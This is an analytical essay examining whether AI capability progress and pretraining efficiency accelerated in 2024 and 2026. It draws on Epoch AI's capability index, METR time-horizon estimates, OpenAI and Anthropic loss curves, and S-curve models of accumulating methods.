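The easier benchmark barely distinguishes between models with capability scores above 150, while the harder one barely distinguishes between those below 140. Results from models tested on both show how much harder the second benchmark is, so researchers can compare an old model tested only on the first with a new one tested only on the second.

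The formula contains only the difference between C and D, multiplied by a. Adding 50 to every capability and difficulty, or doubling them all and halving a, would not change any predicted score. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

### Measuring capability in human time

The time horizon uses a similar curve, but it expresses difficulty in minutes and hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times people took when they succeeded, or an estimate where METR has no reliable times. An AI model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve for the probability of success, which one can write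 as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, β is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. If β is 1 and the horizon is one hour, the model succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

The hour in a one-hour horizon is how long the task takes a person, and models usually finish much faster. The horizon doesn't cover all one-hour jobs, because a program must be able to score the result and the people METR hires know little about the project beforehand, so their times resemble a new employee's.

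### Epoch AI's three analyses

In the first analysis, Epoch AI took the 17 record scores on its index from December 2021 to December 2025 and fitted two straight lines that meet at a bend. The best-fitting date for the bend was 8 April 2024. The record rose 8.3 points a year before then (90% interval 6 to 11) and 15.5 points a year afterwards (13 to 18). The 90% interval for the ratio of the later pace to the earlier one is 1.3 to 3.1. BIC favours the bend over a single line by odds of about 5.7 to 1, which is moderate support and makes little allowance for searching 5,000 candidate dates. The same approach applied to METR's time horizons gave a smaller speed-up, of 40%, in October 2024.

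In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI tested more shapes: a straight line, a line with one bend, five curves that steepen over time, and separate lines for reasoning models and all others. It fitted each to the older models, forecast the next six months, added another model and repeated the process. It did this for four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code.

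The separate lines forecast best on the first three measures. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several of the steepening curves forecast nearly as well, so the report does not establish a precise rate. On WeirdML, a single straight line, which implies no acceleration, forecast best.

The success of the separate lines is weaker evidence that reasoning caused the speed-up than it may seem. Every new record after early 2025 came from a reasoning model, so this forecast effectively ignored the older models and extended a line through the recent ones. That would work well after any speed-up around that time, whether or not reasoning caused it.

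The 14 and 6 points a year mentioned earlier come from Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis, which fitted separate lines to record-setting models: one to 13 reasoning models and the other to 10 non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. On the day OpenAI released o1-preview, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other. Non-reasoning models would have needed about nine months to gain that much at their older pace. By this analysis, the break was both a level shift and a change in slope.

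### METR's shorter doubling time

In March 2025, METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. According to the blog post *METR Time Horizons*, METR also mentioned a possible doubling every three to five months since 2024, based on only six models. By August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025, compared with 210 days historically. METR then revised its tasks, and *METR Time Horizons* gives the new pace as tenfold a year. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gives a doubling about every 3.6 months, which is also tenfold a year.

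The change from 7 to 3.6 months is almost the same acceleration as Epoch AI found in its index. But METR changed the tasks as well as adding newer models, so the 7- and 3.6-month figures aren't strictly comparable.

Errors in the human times affect the estimated pace of progress less than they affect individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with allowances for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people tried. Individual horizons changed a lot, by a factor of 2.3 in one test, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. An error that changes every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, whose quick times would make long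 tasks look shorter than they are, and progress slower than it was. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

Measurements of the newest models are very imprecise. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the model could do most of the tasks, which left few long ones to tell strong models apart. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

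### Could the scale itself create the break?

A point on the ECI does not represent a fixed amount of capability. The distance from 150 to 160 depends on which benchmarks cover that range and on the assumption that scores follow a logistic curve. With other benchmarks or another curve, the same models could keep the same order but have different gaps between them, and a bend in the trend could become a straight line.

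This is a serious objection to the two slopes, because Epoch AI measured them on almost separate parts of the scale. In its data, ordinary models score from 126 to 138 and reasoning models from 137 to 162. If one point above 137 represented a bit less than half as much improvement as one point below it, both groups would have improved at the same pace.

The jump is harder to attribute to distortion in the scale. In December 2024, o1 scored 142.7 and the best ordinary model released that month, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 135.2. Stretching or squeezing the scale would not change their order. The nine-month lead also comes from the lower part of the scale, where Epoch AI had ordinary models for comparison, so distortion higher up would not affect it.

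Doubling the time horizon need not be equally hard at every length, even though the horizon has a natural unit. Using data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

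In this case the correction makes the speed-up larger. The time horizons that Epoch AI used put GPT-4 at 5 minutes in March 2023 and o1 at 39 minutes in December 2024, so the best models crossed most of the easy stretch just before the faster period. Claude Opus 4.5 then reached 289 minutes in November 2025, on the harder part of the scale. From o1, that is a doubling every 3.9 months. (Opus 4.5's own interval is wide, from 109 to 1,225 minutes. Measured to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which came out the same week, the doubling time is 5.4 months.)

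### Mathematics, code and other work

All three measures that sped up lean towards mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works best, so the acceleration may not extend to most other work.

WeirdML shows that the acceleration doesn't even extend to all programming. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained for such tight limits. But the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a moderate change of pace could go undetected.

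METR reports similar exponential growth in several other fields, though the time horizons differ greatly. It also found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of letting a program score it. For the November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models perform worse on tasks that require judgment. To show whether they also improve more slowly on such tasks, METR would need to give the same ones to models from before and after 2024.

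Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a broader version of the objection with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the horizons implied by ECI scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own research work and 41 times as long as Google's. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. These findings are a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job a model can be given. They have little bearing on the 2024 break, because four months of data from 2026 provide no earlier pace for comparison.

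### Sparse early data

Both measures have few strong models from before 2024, so the estimate of the older pace depends heavily on GPT-4. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, GPT-4 scores 126.2, with an interval from 120.8 to 130.1. A line from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 rises 5.8 points a year. That pace would be 8.6 if GPT-4's true score were at the bottom of its interval and 3.9 if it were at the top. Even 8.6 is well below the later pace of 14, but it would make the acceleration 1.6-fold instead of more than twofold.

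For its first analysis, Epoch AI added models from before 2023 and accepted as few as three benchmark scores for some of them. It reports that leaving these models out doesn't change the conclusions much.

GPT-4 was also so far ahead of its time that Claude 3 Opus, released nearly a year later, beat it by only 0.3 points. Any trend that starts with GPT-4 includes that flat year, which lowers the older pace and makes the later one look more like a break. The starting point matters for time horizons too. From GPT-2, whose horizon in 2019 was about 2 seconds, to GPT-4, the horizon doubled every 5.7 months. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, it doubled every 5.6 months, but within that second period the doubling time was 8.8 months before o1-preview and 3.9 months after. The faster pace since 2024 therefore followed an unusually slow period. GPT-2's horizon is extremely uncertain, though. If it was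 about 8 seconds, the top of its interval, the doubling time from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would be 7.5 months.

### A break before the first reasoning model

Epoch AI's best estimate of when scores began rising faster is April 2024, five months before the release of o1-preview. The estimate's 90% interval ends on 19 August 2024, which is also before the release. If reasoning models caused the acceleration, the whole interval is too early.

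One explanation for the fitted bend in April 2024 is that joined lines can't show a jump. If scores jumped in September and then rose faster, the best fit would bend early to meet the higher scores. Extending Epoch AI's later pair of lines backwards shows the size of this effect, since they cross in early February, seven months before the first reasoning models.

The other explanation is that ordinary models had already sped up. After the nearly flat year, the record for ordinary models rose by 11 points between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and GPT-4.5 a year later. GPT-4.5 used far more pretraining compute than its predecessors, and some of the others may have learned from reasoning models' answers, but neither explains the 3.5 points that Claude 3.5 Sonnet added by June 2024. Both explanations are probably partly right. The October 2024 date from the time horizons fits the reasoning-model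 explanation better, which suggests that these methods can't date the break to within a few months.

### OpenAI sped up in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025

Progress sped up at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, according to nostalgebraist, which suggests that the industry's 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's pace did not change that year. OpenAI held most of the records at the time, so its trend and the industry's became nearly the same.

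Scores from Epoch AI show the same pattern. The rates below simply connect the first and last model in each period.

| Company | First model | Last model | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, March 2023 (126.2) | GPT-4o, August 2024 (129.1) | 2 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, September 2024 (136.6) | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 (161.7) | 16 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2, July 2023 (119.5) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 (130.0) | 11 |
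| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 (130.0) | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 (146.9) | 13 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 (146.9) | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 (162.5) | 22 |

OpenAI's first rate is so low because it starts with GPT-4, and nostalgebraist estimates that OpenAI's progress sped up only about twofold. Anthropic's last rate depends heavily on Claude Fable 5. If it ended with Claude Opus 4.8, released twelve days earlier, the rate would be 16 points a year, only slightly higher than before.

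If this picture is right, one company sped up and took the lead in 2024, but the field as a whole did not speed up. The date and size of a single bend fitted to the industry's record would then depend on which company was ahead.

### Why did Anthropic speed up?

For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small METR team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewing about fifteen employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the current speed-up came from AI systems helping with the research.

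Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the main measurement, which uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI and includes scores for unreleased models. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR considers two explanations for the lower figure. The index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, in which case the real acceleration is smaller than 1.9, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

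METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its old pace, AI assistance accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and without it the pace would be roughly 1.2 times the old one. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but thinks other factors played a larger part when it began in late 2025.

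Outsiders can't check the attribution, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The remaining evidence is indirect. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. This inference assumes the new code is as good and concise as the old, and Kwa says others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

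Alternatively, nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration came from switching to large-scale reasoning training, a year after OpenAI did. Anthropic's speed-up was about the same size as OpenAI's in 2024, which nobody credited to coding agents because they were not good enough then. Anthropic had released a reasoning model by February 2025, so on this view the important step was scaling up the training rather than first using it.

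The timing partly supports this reading, because METR itself gives AI assistance a smaller role at the start. Anthropic's explanation of the sudden improvement that came with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 also gives it some support. In a passage quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the company attributes the gains it could identify to human research rather than AI assistance.

Anthropic's gains may also reflect a single jump at Mythos rather than a lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could fit this explanation, but argues that the unreleased models rule it out because they continue along the steeper line. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. There is therefore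 still some acceleration, but part of the 1.9 may be a one-time gain.

If Anthropic was catching up in reinforcement learning, its break is the same one OpenAI had earlier, and each company gets that gain only once. If AI assistance is the main cause, better models should speed up research further, and any company with similar tools should see the same effect. OpenAI's scores showed no sign of that effect up to April 2026. They rose about 15 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and about 17 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro. A clear second acceleration at OpenAI after that would be evidence against the catch-up explanation, unless something else in its training had also changed.

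The explanations are compatible. Anthropic could have sped up in late 2025 by scaling reinforcement learning and then kept up the pace in 2026 with help from the resulting models. That would match METR's account of the timing, and the 80% figure and the comparison with OpenAI would each be roughly right, but for different months.

### From capability scores to algorithmic progress

None of these rates measures algorithmic progress alone, because capability scores also reflect training compute and longer answers. METR's finding about compute covers only Anthropic since October 2025, so it can't show that better methods produced the 2024 break.

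Capability growth and algorithmic progress can also speed up by different amounts. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats capability as effective compute, so on a logarithmic scale the growth rates of training compute and algorithmic gains add. Suppose each contributes 1 unit a year, for a total of 2. If the total doubles to 4 while compute still adds 1, algorithms must add 3, three times as much as before. If algorithms started with two-thirds of the total, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast, which gives Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3 times. By the same arithmetic, if compute growth also sped up in 2024, algorithmic progress could have sped up much less than scores did, or not at all.

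The scores also start too late to measure the pre-2020 rate of progress. Epoch AI found only two usable models from 2019 and 2020 and began its extended series in December 2021, while its standard index begins in 2023. METR's series includes GPT-2 (November 2019) and GPT-3 (May 2020), with time horizons of about 2 and 9 seconds. The recurrent networks and early transformers used to estimate the eight-month doubling time have no score on either scale. A break in 2024 would therefore separate two recent rates of capability growth, the earlier of which already includes the effects of GPT-4, instruction tuning and the Chinchilla rule.

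## Did pretraining speed up in 2026?

The eight-month doubling time came from measurements of pretraining loss, so recent loss figures allow the closest comparison with the pre-2020 rate. Leading developers rarely published these figures until November 2026, when OpenAI released the losses of 13 base models (models that have been pretrained but not post-trained). Anthropic published losses in December. The loss of OpenAI's models fell much faster in 2026 than in the years before. OpenAI did not publish how much compute each model took, so it is harder to say how much of that drop came from better algorithms.

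### OpenAI's 13 models

Pachocki's figures begin with GPT-3.5 and are all losses on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of training. Code is more predictable than prose, so losses on it tend to be lower. o3's loss of 0.902 is a perplexity of about 2.5, compared with about 20 for the loss of 3.0 in the earlier examples.

Mowshowitz saw little change from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, apart from GPT-4.5, and dates the new improvement to GPT-5.3. GPT-5.5 then roughly matched GPT-4.5, GPT-6.2 went far lower, and an unreleased internal model went lower still.

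Cotra, Denain and Cunningham got the two rates mentioned earlier, 0.022 and 0.156 a year, by fitting two joined line segments to the losses, excluding the internal model. The segments meet in February 2026, and the second is 7.1 times as steep as the first. This ratio depends on how one draws the trend. METR's range is about 4 to 10, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish technology site Techkoll.

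Thirteen points are few for a segmented regression, and they don't all come from separate pretraining runs. GPT-4o and o1 have identical losses, presumably because they share a base model. At most about half of the models came out after the bend. The exact ratio therefore deserves little weight, but the fall in loss is large. At the new pace, loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old pace.

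### Why steady growth predicts a slowdown

Loss falls with compute along a power law, which Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. METR's chart plots loss against date on linear axes, so steady growth in compute should give a curve that flattens.

Write K for effective compute, γ for the exponent and E, as before, for the minimum loss. Then

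L − E = aK^(−γ)

If K grows by the same factor every year, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by the same percentage every year, so loss falls by less each year. For example, if loss starts at 0.90 with a floor of 0.3 and an exponent of 0.10, and effective compute grows 12-fold a year, loss falls by 0.13 in the first year, 0.10 in the second and 0.08 in the third. Twelve-fold growth is roughly the early algorithmic rate of 2.8× multiplied by the 4.2× growth in frontier training compute.

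So even a straight line on METR's chart would mean that effective compute was growing faster and faster, and a line that bends downwards would require an even larger change.

The example's drop of 0.13 a year is much closer to OpenAI's pace after February 2026 than to its pace before. By this standard, the slow years from 2022 to 2025 are more unusual than the faster period since, which gives a first hint about the cause.

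### From loss to effective compute

Rearranging the power law gives the growth in effective compute that takes a model from loss L₀ to loss L₁:

K₁/K₀ = [(L₀ − E)/(L₁ − E)]^(1/γ)

Nobody outside OpenAI knows E or γ for this code, so the exponents must come from other work. Ho and colleagues' fit implies an exponent of about 0.05 for compute, with no floor. Gundlach and colleagues measured about 0.10 for transformers, with a floor. The controlled experiments that Whitfill cites give 0.37 for data. Under the Chinchilla rule, data grows as the square root of compute, so this is equivalent to about 0.18 for compute.

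The table uses a loss of 0.90 at the bend, which is close to o3's. Each cell gives the growth in effective compute over the last year at the old pace, followed by the growth over a year at the new pace.

| Exponent γ | No floor | Floor of 0.3 | Floor of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.6× → 45× | 2.1× → 410× | 2.9× → 20,000× |
| 0.10 | 1.3× → 6.7× | 1.4× → 20× | 1.7× → 140× |
| 0.18 | 1.1× → 2.9× | 1.2× → 5.3× | 1.3× → 16× |

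The second numbers range from 3× to 20,000×, which is too wide to be useful, but some cells combine incompatible assumptions. The exponent of 0.05 comes from a fit without a floor, so only the first cell in its row is consistent. The other two exponents describe loss above a floor, so the first cells in their rows are inconsistent. The consistent cells range from 5× to 140×, with 20× somewhere in the middle.

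The relative size of the break depends much less on these assumptions. The exponent divides the logarithm of both growth factors, so it cancels in the ratio between the two periods. In every row, effective compute doubles 8 times as often after the bend as before it if there is no floor, and 9 times as often if the floor is 0.5. With the middle assumptions, the doubling time falls from 23 months to less than 3.

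These figures combine the effects of compute and algorithms, so isolating algorithmic progress requires dividing by the growth in training compute. With the middle figure of 20×, algorithmic progress would be 4.8× a year if OpenAI's training compute grew at the usual 4.2×, and 2× a year if it grew 10×. Compute growth of about 7× would put algorithmic progress at the early rate of 2.8×. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for a chart that would settle this by using training FLOP instead of the date.

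### Two years of delayed progress

OpenAI may simply have been catching up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) calls this the null hypothesis and faults METR for leaving it out. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, close to the bend, it finished a model internally named "Spud", which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI then had unused ideas and computing capacity. The largest training runs are usually thought to take three or four months, and gw puts the gap between Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2 at five or six months, which leaves time for further scale-ups.

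A rough calculation supports this. If a company's pretraining runs stay the same size for two years while frontier budgets grow 4.2-fold a year, it could make its next run about 18 times as large just by catching up. If it also held back two years of algorithmic improvements, those would add another factor of 8 at the early rate. Together, that is a gain of about 140-fold on top of the year's normal growth, enough to account for even the highest figure in the plausible range for 2026.

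The average over the whole record supports the same conclusion. The two fitted segments imply a total fall of about 0.19 from late 2022 to November 2026. Under three matched pairs of assumptions, this corresponds to effective compute growing 2.9× a year (an exponent of 0.05 with no floor), 2.3× (0.10 with a floor of 0.3) or 2.0× (0.18 with a floor of 0.5). All three rates are below the 4.2× annual growth in frontier training compute alone. Despite a fast year after three slow ones, OpenAI's models have not yet reached the pace that the early rate would predict.

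Part of the 2026 fall in loss only recovered a level that OpenAI had already reached. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 in February 2025, but OpenAI's next several models had higher losses, and GPT-5.5 only returned to that level more than a year later. The lowest loss so far therefore did not improve over that period, then dropped steeply.

Some independent evidence supports the account of a stall. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a news article on the disappointing models of that period, reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all shifted their attention from pretraining to fine-tuning and multi-step inference. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions "years of research and big bets" in pretraining and other areas. The phrase is marketing, but it fits a release of accumulated work better than a sudden discovery.

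Research may not have stalled just because the loss was flat, though. If OpenAI spent 2024 and 2025 using better algorithms to make its base models cheaper to train and run, instead of lowering their loss, its efficiency could have improved at the usual rate throughout without showing on the chart. It would then have had fewer unused algorithms and a larger unused budget in 2026.

### Could more compute explain it alone?

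Pretraining probably did not speed up in 2026. The only public hint of how much extra scale lowered OpenAI's loss before the bend comes from GPT-4.5, which used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4 but had a loss only 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's. If each tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by that much, the fall of 0.12 after February 2026 would take about four tenfold increases, or roughly 10,000 times as much compute, and no developer's budget grew by anything close to that.

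More likely, GPT-4.5 used its compute inefficiently. Under the table's middle assumptions, ten times the compute should have lowered its loss by about 0.12, not 0.028. Something in the run, perhaps its data or its settings, must have worked badly at that scale, which is also what gw means by a failure to scale pretraining. Fixing such a problem makes later models much more efficient than GPT-4.5, and a loss-based estimate would count the fix as algorithmic progress, even though a company can make it only once.

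New methods could also have contributed, including ones that help mainly in very large models. Patel and Han (2026) provide a baseline for normal progress in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. For runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 over the six years, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold, or 1.9× a year. Patel and Han expect data quality to matter less for larger models, which can absorb more text of mixed quality.

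Public methods improve 1.9× a year, so reaching 20× would also require a tenfold rise in compute. OpenAI's private methods may be improving faster than public ones, but the loss data can't show whether they are.

### Did AI systems do the research?

Pachocki's forecast suggests that AI was not the main cause of the bend. In Lorica's summary, he thinks a burst of algorithmic breakthroughs, with AI contributing, could come as early as 2027. If AI had already driven the improvement in early 2026, he would have less reason to place that burst in the future.

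The timing also makes AI assistance a better explanation for GPT-6.2 and the internal model than for the first models after the bend. If Spud took three or four months to train and was finished in March 2026, OpenAI had to settle most of its design by the end of 2025. In METR's study of Anthropic, AI assistance played a smaller role then, and a large one by October 2026. AI assistance could keep loss falling quickly after OpenAI has used up its backlog, so the 2027 models should help distinguish the two explanations. If the pace drops back towards what normal compute growth would give, the bend was mostly recovery.

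### Tokenizers, test text and training data

Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how a model divides up the text. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's figures may not correct for the change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which increased the vocabulary from about 100,000 tokens to about 200,000. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict.

Suppose a piece of code takes 1,000 tokens with the old tokenizer and 950 with the new one. An old model with a loss of 0.900 per token has a total loss of 900. A new model that predicts the code equally well has the same total loss, so its loss per token is 900/950, or 0.947. That increase of 0.047 would hide more than two years of progress at the old pace. Correcting for it would make the older trend steeper and cut the ratio between the two periods' rates of improvement from about 7 to about 4.

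But this change came in 2024, so it can't have produced a fall in 2026. Another change could have done so only by splitting the code into about 15% more tokens, the opposite of what the 2024 change did. Reporting loss per character would remove the doubt.

The small test set is another concern. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts it. A small sample makes each model's loss uncertain, but every model was tested on the same text, so an easy sample would lower all their losses together. To distort the curve's shape, the sample would have to be especially easy for the newer models. That could happen if the code is recent and uses tools that were absent from older models' training data.

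The content of the training data matters more. Raschka lists the share of code in the mix among the dull decisions that improve pretraining. If OpenAI raised that share in 2026, as a company selling coding agents might, loss on code would fall faster than loss on other text. Patel and Han refused to compare their models by loss on a fixed text because they had trained them on different data. Ho and colleagues' early estimate has a similar weakness, but it used three texts and hundreds of models from many developers. OpenAI's record covers only its own models and one kind of text, which it has an interest in predicting well.

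None of these possible problems looks large enough to account for the whole fall of 0.12, but they make the fall an unreliable measure of how much better the models became at predicting text in general.

### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan published Anthropic's losses on 4 December 2026, partly in response to Pachocki. The companies used different test texts, and a fall of 0.1 means something different on each, so readers can't compare the values or the slopes. They can compare only the shapes of the curves and the dates of any bends.

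According to a METR update reported by Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. METR attributes part of this difference to earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat and Anthropic's kept falling.

The recovery explanation predicts this, because a company that never stalled had less to catch up on, so its curve should bend less. The comparison counts against AI assistance as the main cause. METR found that AI systems were substantially speeding up Anthropic's research in 2026, so if they also drove the fall in loss, Anthropic's curve should bend at least as sharply as OpenAI's.

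However, recovery at OpenAI can't explain the milder bend in Anthropic's curve. If that bend is real, something the two companies share must have contributed, possibly larger computing clusters or AI assistance. METR calls the acceleration at Anthropic only apparent, and curves from two companies are not enough to choose between these explanations.

### Why capability scores show no matching break

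A better base model should normally lead to a better finished model. But METR sees no break in early 2026 in the ECI or in its own METR Capability Index (MCI), which Kinniment and colleagues used in their November update.

GPT-4.5 shows how large the mismatch is. It scored about 9 points above GPT-4o on Epoch AI's index, and its loss was 0.028 lower. At that ratio, a 0.12 drop in loss would produce an obvious jump of about 37 points, or more than two and a half years of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year.

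On 5 December, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation. According to Techkoll, they think models differ in two ways that matter for benchmarks: how well the base model predicts text, and how effectively the finished model uses additional output tokens. A model can get better at using tokens without much change in its loss. The balance between the two abilities has varied across OpenAI's models over time. Both indices let models use as many output tokens as are useful, so the scores reflect both abilities. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a research note, a format it reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

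OpenAI's models fit the first half of the idea well. GPT-5.5 has about the same loss as GPT-4.5, but GPT-5.5 Pro scores 24 points higher than GPT-4.5 on Epoch AI's index. Better prediction of code can explain almost none of that gap. From 2024 to early 2026, OpenAI's scores could therefore rise quickly while its loss stayed about the same.

If pretraining began to contribute much more in 2026 and the overall rate of progress did not change, gains from reasoning training must have slowed at about the same time. That could be a coincidence, but the two changes could also be connected, because a company has a limited number of researchers and chips, and OpenAI may have moved some of them from reinforcement learning back to pretraining. The gains from scaling up reasoning training may also have been running out, as expected if that training gives only a one-time boost.

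A simpler possibility is that progress on the indices did speed up, but by too little to detect. At 14 points a year, the best score rises by about 10 points in nine months. A 40% speed-up would add only 4 more, which is about the uncertainty in a single model's score. This would still leave most of the 37 points unexplained, so the exchange rate from GPT-4.5 must also be too generous. Its 9-point lead over GPT-4o probably included improvements in post-training.

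Researchers can test METR's hypothesis by giving OpenAI's models from before and after February 2026 the same tasks with the same short limit on output. A model that can't write at length has to rely more on its base model, so if the hypothesis is right, the trend in scores should bend in early 2026 as the trend in loss did.

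## Could one continuous process explain the whole record?

Charts of AI progress seem to bend in several places: around 2017 in the early loss data, in 2024 in capability scores, and in February 2026 in OpenAI's pretraining losses. A continuous process could explain these bends in three ways. Progress may come from a steady supply of new methods, each of which eventually stops producing gains. It may depend on compute and research effort rather than time. Or the eight-month doubling time may have continued while people changed what they measured.

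### A steady trend made of methods that run out

Most methods give a limited gain. A new one adds little at first, then a lot as it spreads and matures, then little again, so its total gain follows an S-curve. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes the best-known version of this argument, from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He held that each technology levels off, but its successors build on it, and the resulting "cascade of S-curves" adds up to exponential growth.

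Take four invented methods that arrive three years apart. Each eventually adds 4.5 doublings of training efficiency, or about 23-fold, and its contribution by year t is

4.5 / (1 + e^(−(t − m)))

where m is the year in which the method has delivered half its gain: year 2 for method A, 5 for B, 8 for C and 11 for D. The table gives the doublings that each adds in successive three-year periods.

| Years | A | B | C | D | Total |
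|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 2.04 | 2.04 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 4.29 |
| 5 to 8 | 0.20 | 2.04 | 2.04 | 0.20 | 4.48 |
| 8 to 11 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 2.04 | 2.04 | 4.29 |
| 11 to 14 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 2.04 | 2.25 |

From year 2 to year 11, total efficiency doubles about every eight months. But B's contribution rises from 0.2 doublings a year in year 2 to 1.1 in year 5, so a benchmark that mostly reflects B would show a dramatic break. After year 11 there is no fifth method, and growth in total efficiency slows sharply.

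Reasoning models could be one more curve of this kind. Ho and Berg estimate a tenfold gain, and one gain of that size every 27 months would sustain the old pace.

This argument can fit almost any record. If D were worth 9 doublings instead of 4.5, efficiency would double every 5.7 months between years 8 and 11, but the record would still be a sum of four S-curves. The long-run pace is the average size of a gain divided by the average time between gains, here 4.5/3, or 1.5 doublings a year. A lasting change in either average would be a structural break. The S-curve account is therefore evidence against a break only if its supporters say in advance how large new curves are and how often they appear.

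Variation among methods makes the test even harder. *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* argues that innovations differ so much in size and speed that their sum would fluctuate almost at random around the long-term trend. If so, a few years of fast progress could be due to chance.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, did commit to specific curves. They modelled METR's time horizon, h, as

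h = γ₁ · b(t) · (1 + γ₂ · r(t))

where b and r are S-curves for the base model and for reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their weights. (On a logarithmic scale the product becomes a sum, as in the example.) In their fit to 15 record-setting models, base capability passed its midpoint in November 2024 and reasoning was due to pass its own in June 2026. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026 and then levelled off. A simpler fit, with one S-curve for everything, put the midpoint in June 2025, already in the past.

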